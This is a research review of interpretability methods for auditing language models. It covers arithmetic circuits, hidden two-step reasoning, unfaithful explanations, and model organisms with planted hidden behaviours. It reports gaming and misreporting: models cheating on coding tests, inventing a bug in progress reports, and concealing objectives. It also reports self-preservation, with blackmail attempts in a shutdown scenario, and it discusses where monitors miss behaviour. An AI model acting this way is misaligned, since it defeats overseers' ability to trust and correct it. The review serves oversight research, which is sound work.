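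Contrast sets can refute a claimed rule but can't confirm it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which describes the method for language tasks, calls this "solely negative predictive power". A model that checked two columns instead of one would pass the test above and fail only when the digits in each column add up to 9, as in 1,447 + 2,555 = 4,002. It would be wrong on 0.5% of longer random sums, and a model that checked three columns would be wrong on 0.05%. Each extra column makes errors ten times rarer in random testing and requires a new contrast set.

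The errors of larger models can suggest where to look. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several frontier models from 2025 to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were at borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. GPT-5 more often misaligned the two numbers, and it was noticeably more accurate when their length was a multiple of three. Column addition gives no reason to expect that pattern, but GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three. When a property of the input that is irrelevant to the supposed rule predicts errors, that is good evidence that the rule isn't the whole computation.

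A model may also use different computations for different inputs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a simple curve to the fall in accuracy as numbers get longer. The curve fit two models well but did not fit Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt forced Gemini Pro to follow one fixed digit-by-digit procedure, the curve did fit. The most likely explanation is that Gemini Pro had been switching methods depending on the length of the numbers. If so, a contrast test on short numbers would reveal little about long ones.

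### What arithmetic circuits compute

Contrast inputs test a model from the outside, but researchers have also looked for the algorithm inside. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. On one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a lookup feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

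When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the features behind its answer in that conversation were the same as before. An auditor who believed the model's account of its mechanism would have been wrong, even though the answer was right and the method it described would have produced that answer.

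Even a typical mistake might not reveal the real method. If the estimate were too far off, the model would presumably give the wrong number ending in 5, off by exactly ten, but a person who forgot the carry would also be off by ten. A sum such as 31 + 52 is a better test because it has no carry to forget. An answer of 73 or 93 would point to a bad estimate.

Earlier work had already cast doubt on the idea that models add using a single algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a circuit in Llama3-8B that reproduced 96% of the model's performance on simple arithmetic, as measured by a standard faithfulness score. Many different algorithms could have produced that score. The team then examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and could classify 91% of them as simple heuristics. For example, one neuron is active when the result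 of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many such small increases combine to produce the right answer. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95%, so the remaining heuristics often made up for the loss.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of an algorithm. Later work makes the distinction less clear. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a neuron that responds to results with a certain remainder may be part of a circuit for a particular digit. A neuron that is active for all sums ending in 5 looks like a heuristic on its own, but ten such neurons, one for each final digit, would form a procedure for finding the units digit.

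The best evidence for a general procedure comes from Llama-3.1-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. Models represent the months as points on a circle, so a natural guess is that the model moves six steps around it. Alternatively, the model might compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

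The two explanations predict the same answers to ordinary questions, so the researchers compared the model's internal results. One month after August and thirteen months after August are both September, but the sums are 9 and 21. If the model worked on the circle, its internal result should be the same for both questions. The researchers took that result from layer 18 and inserted it into a plain addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, so questions that share a month tended to produce different numbers. It never named a month. At the position where the model computes the answer, the circle didn't appear until layers 22 to 25, after the addition was finished.

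A monitor on the circle would therefore have been watching a readable representation that the addition bypasses.

The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They fall into clusters that each track the sum at one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The period-2 cluster can distinguish 14 from 15 but not 14 from 16, and the others narrow the answer down. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns against speaking of "the" addition circuit because the parallel computations determine the answer only together. The model may also have other routes to the answer. Feucht and colleagues had to set the clusters' signals to ten times their natural strength to change the model's answers, which suggests that something downstream was counteracting the change.

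Every account is weakest on carrying. The newest of these studies, Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), looked for carries in successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could read the carries from the activations. To test whether the model used them, Dalton chose 64 pairs of problems in which changing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, then exchanged activations between the problems in each pair. A method that learns which part of the activation to exchange produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at the earliest stage and 12.5% at the last. Exchanging whole activations at the chosen layer and positions never produced the predicted answer.

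So the carry was present, but Dalton could not show that the model uses it as column addition would. The failures don't prove that the model uses something else, because the carry might be spread over more places than the interventions reached. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own tests on comparing quantities. The tests favour heuristics but can't identify a unique algorithm, and exact computation may coexist with the heuristics in one model.

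### Two facts or one association

The same problem arises with questions that require combining two facts, where it bears more directly on safety. A monitor that reads a model's text will catch most complicated plans if the model can combine facts only by writing out the steps, but it may not if the model can do the steps without writing them out.

A prompt might ask for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson is American, so the model could reach the same answer from her name and the word "country" without finding the year.

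A filter for such shortcuts keeps only questions for which the model gives both facts correctly when asked for each separately. It drops questions that the model still answers correctly when part of the question is missing, which would remove the Johansson example. It also drops questions whose subject and answer appear together in training documents, since the model may have memorised the pair. This last step is the hardest, because training sets are enormous and usually secret. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites evidence that memorised answers account for most, but not all, of the success on such questions.

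The model may also have a shortcut on the questions that remain after filtering. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut running alongside it. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. As with the swaps of France and Paris discussed earlier, the successful swap doesn't show that the model needs the two-step route.

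Balesni and colleagues avoided the filtering problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. No training document linked Russ to Showing, so only two-step recall could produce the answer. The models knew the separate facts and usually succeeded when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

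One possible reason for the failure is that the facts are stored in the wrong order. A model passes through its layers once for each token, so it has to look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. The researchers forced the spouse facts into lower layers and the birthplace facts into higher ones, but the models still failed.

Models can reason silently, despite this failure. The same models succeeded when both invented facts had appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one of the facts was natural, for example when they had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python and had to name its creator. Removing every shortcut had made the task unnatural, which partly explains the failure. An auditor who took the failure as proof that models can't reason silently would have been too confident in monitoring written reasoning.

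In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) combined natural facts in ways that hardly anyone would have written down, such as asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He also avoided descriptions that work like names, such as "the 17th US president", which leads so directly to Andrew Johnson that a question about his birthday has only one real step.

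| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information about the answer but gives the model more positions at which to compute, and it raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Gemini's figures are somewhat less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off its reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly. Better-known facts raised Opus 4's score from 31% to 52%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

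Silent two-step recall therefore exists and has improved quickly, but it does not come automatically with training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to eight billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. The test listed three people's birth years, stated that three other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

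Reading out the intermediate fact wouldn't establish how a model got its answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate fact correctly, but its higher layers often failed to use it.

### Explanations that take a shortcut

The account of 36 + 59 has its own weakness, because Lindsey and colleagues traced a replacement for the model rather than the model itself. The replacement substitutes 30 million features, which are easier to interpret, for the MLP neurons. These features come from a *transcoder*, a component that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, with a penalty for using many features at once. A transcoder can match the layer's outputs but compute them differently, and the trace would then accurately describe the replacement's mechanism but not the original model's.

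Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this happening in a case simple enough to check by hand. The original "model" takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each output depends on only one input. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features, two for each position in the list.

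He then made one input appear repeatedly in the training data. This input, p, has 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature:

y = p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three inputs, and λ and b are learned numbers. Suppose λ is 2 and b is 5. For p itself the sum is 3, so the feature has strength 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 and correctly outputs p. For an input with a single 1, the result is negative and the feature stays off. The transcoder learns this feature because of the penalty, since handling p takes three active features without memorisation and only one with it.

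The transcoder and the original model give the same outputs on p through different mechanisms, and a small change to the input reveals the difference. When the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original model raises its first output to 1.1 and leaves the other two at 1. The transcoder raises all three outputs to 1.2 if the memorised feature is still the only active one. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the model has memorised p and treats its three inputs as a unit, although the model does not treat p specially.

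Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the same kind of matrix of input-output effects that the J-lens averages. At p, the original's Jacobian has entries only on the diagonal, because no input affects another's output. The memorised feature fills in the entries between the first three positions. Training can therefore penalise the difference between the two Jacobians, J for the original and K for the transcoder:

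penalty = ‖J − K‖²

Computing the full matrices for a real layer would take a great deal of compute. But if v is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Jv − Kv‖² equals the penalty, and each product takes little compute. In effect, training compares how the two components respond to many small random nudges. In the toy model this removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

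The remedy has two known limits. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the training loss. And a real model probably stores many features across shared neurons, which blurs its Jacobian, so a transcoder that matched it exactly would reproduce the blur. Olah presents the work as preliminary and notes that a transcoder must match the original after every layer, which leaves it less room to diverge than matching only the final answer would.

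For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the main safeguard was to test the traced account on the original model. One test used a citation from the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the original model uses something like the lookup. But some of the checks had to succeed because of how the method holds earlier layers fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

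### Shortcuts behind written reasoning

Many developers treat the reasoning a model writes before its answer as if it were the mechanism. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from 1,000 papers on written reasoning, that 21.7% rely on it as an account of how the model reached its answer. The paper also describes *latent shortcuts*, in which the text gives a coherent derivation but the model reaches some or all of the answer by another route. Readers can't detect these shortcuts from the text, because the text is consistent.

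Tests with planted hints measure how often models' explanations omit something that influenced their answers. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hinted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though they note a criticism that such tests overstate the problem. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which the prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate value that would lead there, and presented this as a calculation.

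A model's written reasoning can still contribute to its answer. Dalton blocked Olmo-3's attention to individual passages of its own reasoning and measured how much its later predictions changed. Blocking passages that applied a carry had a larger effect in the two later training stages than in the earliest, while blocking passages that repeated the question or dealt with formatting had little effect at any stage. Written reasoning is also harder to bypass on tasks the model can't do without writing it out, so an auditor who wants to rely on it can first check how the model scores when it has to answer immediately.

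## Testing the tools on models with known hidden behaviour

Researchers can measure how often a tool misses something only if they already know what there is to find. They rarely know this for ordinary models, because nobody has a full list of a production model's behaviours or of the components behind each one. So researchers plant something in a model, run the tool, and count how often it finds what they planted.

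Suppose researchers train a model to cheat on coding tasks, and the tool shows signs of cheating in 30 of the 40 cases where the model cheats. The tool's readout sensitivity for cheating is then 75%. The researchers can calculate this without knowing how the model cheats. They can measure the false-alarm rate by running the tool on an otherwise similar model that doesn't cheat.

The sensitivity of a bypass test is the probability that it detects a bypass that is present. Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers have to know the model's internal routes. They might build 20 models that each have a second route to the same answer, then count how many of those routes a removal test detects.

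### Networks with known circuits

Tracr (2023) converts a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because the algorithm is known, researchers can check a circuit-finding method's results against it. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on these synthetic models may not apply to naturally trained ones.

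In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the networks more realistic by training them. Their procedure pushes a network's internal computation to match a chosen diagram and prevents components outside the diagram from affecting the output. They trained networks to implement Tracr programs and the larger circuit for the indirect-object task.

Blocking the components outside the circuit makes the correct answer clear, but it also removes the bypasses. The circuit is the only route in these networks by design, so a method can get a perfect score without having to detect a second one. InterpBench can therefore show whether a method finds a circuit, but it provides little evidence about whether a test would detect a bypass.

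The usual faithfulness score can fail even without bypasses. Geng and colleagues tested it on ten InterpBench networks, where the known circuits gave the network's answer on 97 to 100% of held-out prompts. They then made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some connections for others. On one network, when zeros replaced the signals from outside the circuit, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and a rival. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average. When activations from other prompts were used instead of zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in only 1% of comparisons.

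The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 covers both pretrained and synthetic models, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On the benchmark, these features located the variables that a model uses about as well as raw neurons did, which is disappointing because the method was designed to find more meaningful units.

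In a pretrained model, the closest thing to a correct answer is a circuit that people have already worked out. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares the circuits found by six automated methods with the published indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. One method's circuit had a perfect ablation score, but none of its top heads were in the published circuit. The method with the best overlap found two thirds of the published heads but scored only 0.217 on ablation. The first method might have found a real alternative route, or the ablation test might be too easy to pass. Comparing with the published circuit can't show which, because that circuit is incomplete.

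In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted circuits at a known location in real language models. They froze the original model and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, in which only a few units are active at each token. Training examples for one behaviour could change only a reserved group of these units, so the behaviour had to develop there. Their search accepts a circuit only if removing it eliminates the behaviour on every test prompt and the circuit alone preserves the behaviour to within sampling error. The recovered circuits lay largely inside the reserved group, far more than chance would predict.

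The removal rule is stricter than an average over test prompts, because a circuit fails if a leftover route works on even one of them. But unlike most auditors, the researchers only had to search the adapter, because the frozen model had never learned the behaviour. In an ordinary model, training has changed weights everywhere, so a second route could be in any layer.

### Planted objectives in the workspace study

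A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two of them.

The first had learned reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints, or saved versions of the model:

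1. a baseline that had received no training related to cheating
2. the model after fine-tuning on synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat on coding tasks
3. the same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, by which time it often cheated and also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained
4. the model after safety training, which made it behave well in chat but not in agentic coding

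Each checkpoint received 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten in the readout.

One prompt asked for a function to validate credit-card numbers. The researchers made the response begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. It showed words like "code" and "request" for the baseline, but "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the other three checkpoints, although nothing in the request invited deception. Across the 40 prompts, the lens showed essentially none of the deception-related words for the baseline at that position. The signal was already substantial after training on the synthetic documents, grew during reinforcement learning and weakened after safety training.

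On non-coding prompts, the lens showed no signal at any checkpoint. Gurnee and colleagues consider this consistent with coding-specific misalignment. That interpretation fits the fourth checkpoint better than the third, which misbehaved more broadly. Perhaps the non-coding prompts gave the third checkpoint no occasion to misbehave, or the lens missed something. Either way, an auditor who used only those prompts would have cleared all three misaligned models.

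The experiment also doesn't measure readout sensitivity as defined above, because the researchers compared whole models on innocent requests and did not sort the responses by whether the model had cheated. The lens detected a disposition, but the counts don't measure how often it would show signs of cheating while the model was actually cheating. It is also unclear whether the words reflect intent, because they appeared before any reinforcement learning, in a model that had just been trained on many documents about cheating.

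The second organism had learned from its training that reward models, which score a model's responses as it trains, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to those biases and concealed this. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words for questions about the model itself, requests that touched on a bias, and unrelated questions. Neither word appeared in a baseline model, or when the older logit lens was applied to the organism at the same positions.

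In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls this result very impressive, because finding the objective had previously taken many researchers a while. But he doubts it would generalise to real models, since he thinks training a model organism tends to make it think about the subject of that training all the time. Signs of the objective appeared even on questions unrelated to reward models, such as "What is 17 times 23?", which gives his doubt some support. A natural objective might become active only when it is relevant, and an auditor would then need the right prompt to see it.

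### A label for every prompt

The ideal model organism would show, for each prompt, whether the hidden state was present. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built one for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to keep the symbol in its answers but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning.

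How often the model writes the symbol depends on what it is told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it wrote the symbol in 5% of answers by default and in 94% when told in the system prompt that this was an evaluation. When it was told the opposite, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset shown.

The researchers then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built every tool on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each score below is the probability that a tool ranks a random prompt with the symbol above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

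| Prompts | J-lens, best readout | J-lens, Anthropic's words | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

No tool was reliable, and the table overstates their performance. Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 J-lens readouts at 11 positions, and the second column reports only the one that scored best on these same prompts. The BBH scores are also suspect because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with a score of 0.97.

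Some of the apparent misses may be due to flaws in the label. The symbol's appearance correlates much more strongly with signs of an exam question, such as a fixed answer format, than with signs that a request is a safety test. In one set of agentic tasks, the model wrote the symbol less than 1% of the time even when told it was under evaluation, so a tool that detected awareness there would have counted as wrong.

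The two J-lens columns differ only in which words the researchers counted and how they combined them. The better readout used a longer list and subtracted the weight of words about ordinary deployment. So at least some of the failure of Anthropic's list came from its vocabulary rather than from a bypass of the J-space. The remaining failures are ambiguous because training the model not to mention evaluations might also have changed how it represents them, and tools built on the original model could miss that change.

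### Removing a concept and measuring the behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a production model's behaviour depends on the evaluation awareness in its readout, by removing the concepts that express it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens while the model was still reading.

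The researchers removed the directions for these and similar words throughout the readable band of layers and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

Nanda's less interesting explanation is that the ablation might have changed behaviour mainly by suppressing words. Removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and a model that has written "this is a test" in its reasoning will then act accordingly. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. At the 7% rate seen after the ablation, about four of those runs would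 have included blackmail. However, they are not a random sample, since the model may fail to mention testing mostly in versions of the scenario where it is unlikely to attempt blackmail anyway. A cleaner control would block the same words at the output without changing the activations.

Counterfactual reflection training provides a more direct measure of partial bypass. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished agentic tasks and added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on what it was doing. They trained the model only on its answers, which drew on ethical principles. Its behaviour improved even in later tests that didn't include the question, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the J-space. The researchers then removed the directions for those words from both the original and the trained model.

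In one test, an agent had to write progress reports after failing to find a software bug and inventing one. In the other, the model had a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more dishonesty.

| | Invented bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, concepts removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
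| Trained model, concepts removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Gain from training | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Gain from training, concepts removed | 0.03 | 0.25 |

On the first test, removing the concepts eliminated about five sixths of the gain, so the improvement depended almost entirely on them. On the second test, about three quarters of the gain survived after removing the concepts from both the trained model and the original. The removal raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, a change equal to just over half the gain, but this overstates the loss because the removal also made the original model more deceptive.

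Most of the improvement on the second test therefore bypassed the examined concepts, though it may still have used the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed 176 directions in the first test but only 63 in the second, and both sets came from a hand-picked list of words about ethics and reflection. They suggest that the rest of the improvement used other concepts in the workspace, or changes that the lens doesn't capture. Removing a wider set of concepts and repeating the comparison between altered models would help distinguish these possibilities.

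### How the planting method changes the result

A tool that finds 80% of planted behaviours can be expected to find a similar share of natural ones only if the two are about equally easy to detect. The evidence suggests they may not be, because even among planted behaviours, ease of detection varies greatly with the training method.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to one country's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a more effective method. An AI investigator then used various tools to examine each model, 16 times per tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

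Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but in only 22% on conversation-trained models with the stronger version. On the easier group, tools that read or alter activations raised success to 47%, from 40% with chatting alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the investigator slightly worse. The best tools for the whole set used a second model to generate many varied prompts, without looking inside the model being tested.

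These scores measure the investigator as well as the tool. In one model that faked solutions by hard-coding the answers to tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A low score in AuditBench can mean that the tool showed a sign of the behaviour and the investigator didn't understand it. The tool's output would still count as a success under readout sensitivity.

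In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each show one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models with a quirk.

Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in directly trained models but only 16% in students of those models. When the original model had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rate for its students fell to 6%. The J-lens showed a similar decline, though the researchers tested it on fewer students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural data, while a student learns the quirk from more ordinary text. Most of the strongest results required comparing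 the model with a reference model that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a new model may not have.

How well model comparison works depends on how researchers planted the hidden behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a method that compares models with a reference made large gains on AuditBench's document-trained models, but performed about as well as the baseline on models trained on conversations. Some tools learn from models with planted behaviours, such as one from Anthropic that fine-tunes these models to describe their behaviours in words. These tools need testing on behaviours planted in ways that their training did not cover.

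Organisms can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models with the same false beliefs about cakes. Both showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one could no longer hold an ordinary conversation and kept repeating itself. The logit lens showed words related to the planted behaviour more often in the model that could still converse. Across 19 organisms, the lens did better on those that retained more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A tool might therefore miss a planted behaviour because training damaged the model.

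Scores on model organisms can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a tool works on natural behaviour, and there is no simple way to correct for this. For bypasses, overestimation is probably the more worrying error. Researchers usually plant a behaviour through brief, concentrated training on one subject. A production model might acquire a bad habit over a much longer period, through small rewards spread across many tasks, which would give the habit far more opportunity to become automatic.

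### Training a behaviour for longer and longer

To test the suggestion that heavily practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, researchers would need to control how much a model organism practises it. They would start with a behaviour that clearly depends on a readable concept, so that removing the concept stops the behaviour. They would then continue the same training and save the model at regular intervals. For each saved version, they would collect cases in which the model shows the behaviour, record how often the readout gives a sign of it, and test whether removing the concept still stops it.

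| Readout after more practice | Behaviour when the concept is removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the concept | Stops | The behaviour still depends on the concept |
| Shows the concept | Continues | The behaviour bypasses the concept, but a monitor would still give a warning |
| Shows nothing | Continues | The behaviour may bypass the concept, and a monitor would miss it |

The last result would need a further check, because training can also change the directions a model uses for its concepts. The researchers would have to refit and revalidate the lens at each stage and look for the concept with a second kind of tool.

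No study published in 2026 appears to have run this test in full. The four reward-hacking checkpoints come closest. Between the second and third, the model practised cheating through reinforcement learning, and the signal grew stronger. It should have weakened if that amount of practice had made cheating automatic. The signal did weaken after safety training, but that training is meant to reduce misbehaviour, so the decline doesn't show that cheating had become automatic. Four checkpoints with three different kinds of training can't provide a curve of signal strength against practice, and the researchers did not test at each checkpoint whether cheating depended on the words in the readout.

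*hacktrace* (2026) compares J-lens readouts before and after reinforcement learning on coding problems. The difference between the readouts for cheating and honest solutions hardly changed while the model was writing code (cosine similarity 0.95), but changed more when the model reported on its own solution (0.61). The lens may largely have reflected words in the code, because 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment. The first result is therefore less reassuring than it seems for monitors that read the model as it writes. Some training runs lasted three times as long, but by the end none produced a passing solution that counted as cheating, so there was no practised cheating to examine.

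Training can also teach a model to bypass an intermediate step. The tasks in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) require a model to look up one record and use the result to find a second. A model trained on examples in which certain pairings never changed was right on 98% of familiar cases, even when the researchers blocked the second record. Its accuracy fell to zero when they changed the pairings. Practice might produce this kind of shortcut, but the experiment varied the training examples, not the amount of practice.

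*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) tests how 15 models process repeated words, and finds automatic processing in base models but more controlled processing in models trained to follow instructions. The word "automatic" can mislead here because the repetition takes place within a prompt, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when training rewards one behaviour thousands of times.

The graded-practice test looks feasible on open models, because researchers can save as many checkpoints as they like and refit the lens for each one with little compute. The organism with the § symbol would be a reasonable starting point, because its label would identify the relevant cases at every stage. Szablewski and colleagues also recommend training each quirk to several levels of strength, which they have not yet done. That would help separate the effect of practice from that of strength, since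 a behaviour that occurs more often may be easier to detect even as the model comes to depend less on the concept the tool reads.

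## Proofs over all inputs and detection of unusual mechanisms

An auditor can run every test from the earlier sections and still miss a bypass, because the tests cover only the inputs and interventions that somebody thought to try. A proof could cover every input in advance. Without a proof, a monitor could check, as each new input arrives, whether the model is producing its answer in the usual way. Both approaches need an account of what it means for a network to work one way rather than another, and the leading account, causal abstraction, has serious gaps.

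### Proofs that assume the worst

The simplest way to prove that a model behaves well on every input is to run it on every input. This is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether understanding a model's mechanism can make the proof shorter.

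They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could check the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. To find the largest number, the head gives a number about 3.4 times more attention than the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 5, 20, 41, 12, it attends almost entirely to 41.

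A compact proof has two parts. One is a program that computes a number from a model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number cannot exceed the model's accuracy. Running the program on a particular model gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and the length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the run takes.

Knowing the mechanism saves computation. The head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of distracting numbers can distort the output roughly no more than the worst of them alone. To certify the sequence 5, 20, 41, 12, it is enough to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 41, 12 and 20, 20, 41, 12. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

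Gross and colleagues assume that the parts of the model left out of the explanation take the values that would hurt accuracy most. The bound in a compact proof therefore allows for the most damage that a bypass in those parts could do, even if the bypass is inactive on the test inputs, where ablation and causal scrubbing can miss it.

This pessimism weakens the guarantees. The team wrote 102 proof strategies, and these four are typical. Each guarantee is an average over the 151 models.

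| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use a cheap worst-case bound on errors in the attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five points lower. With still less computation, the guarantee falls quickly.

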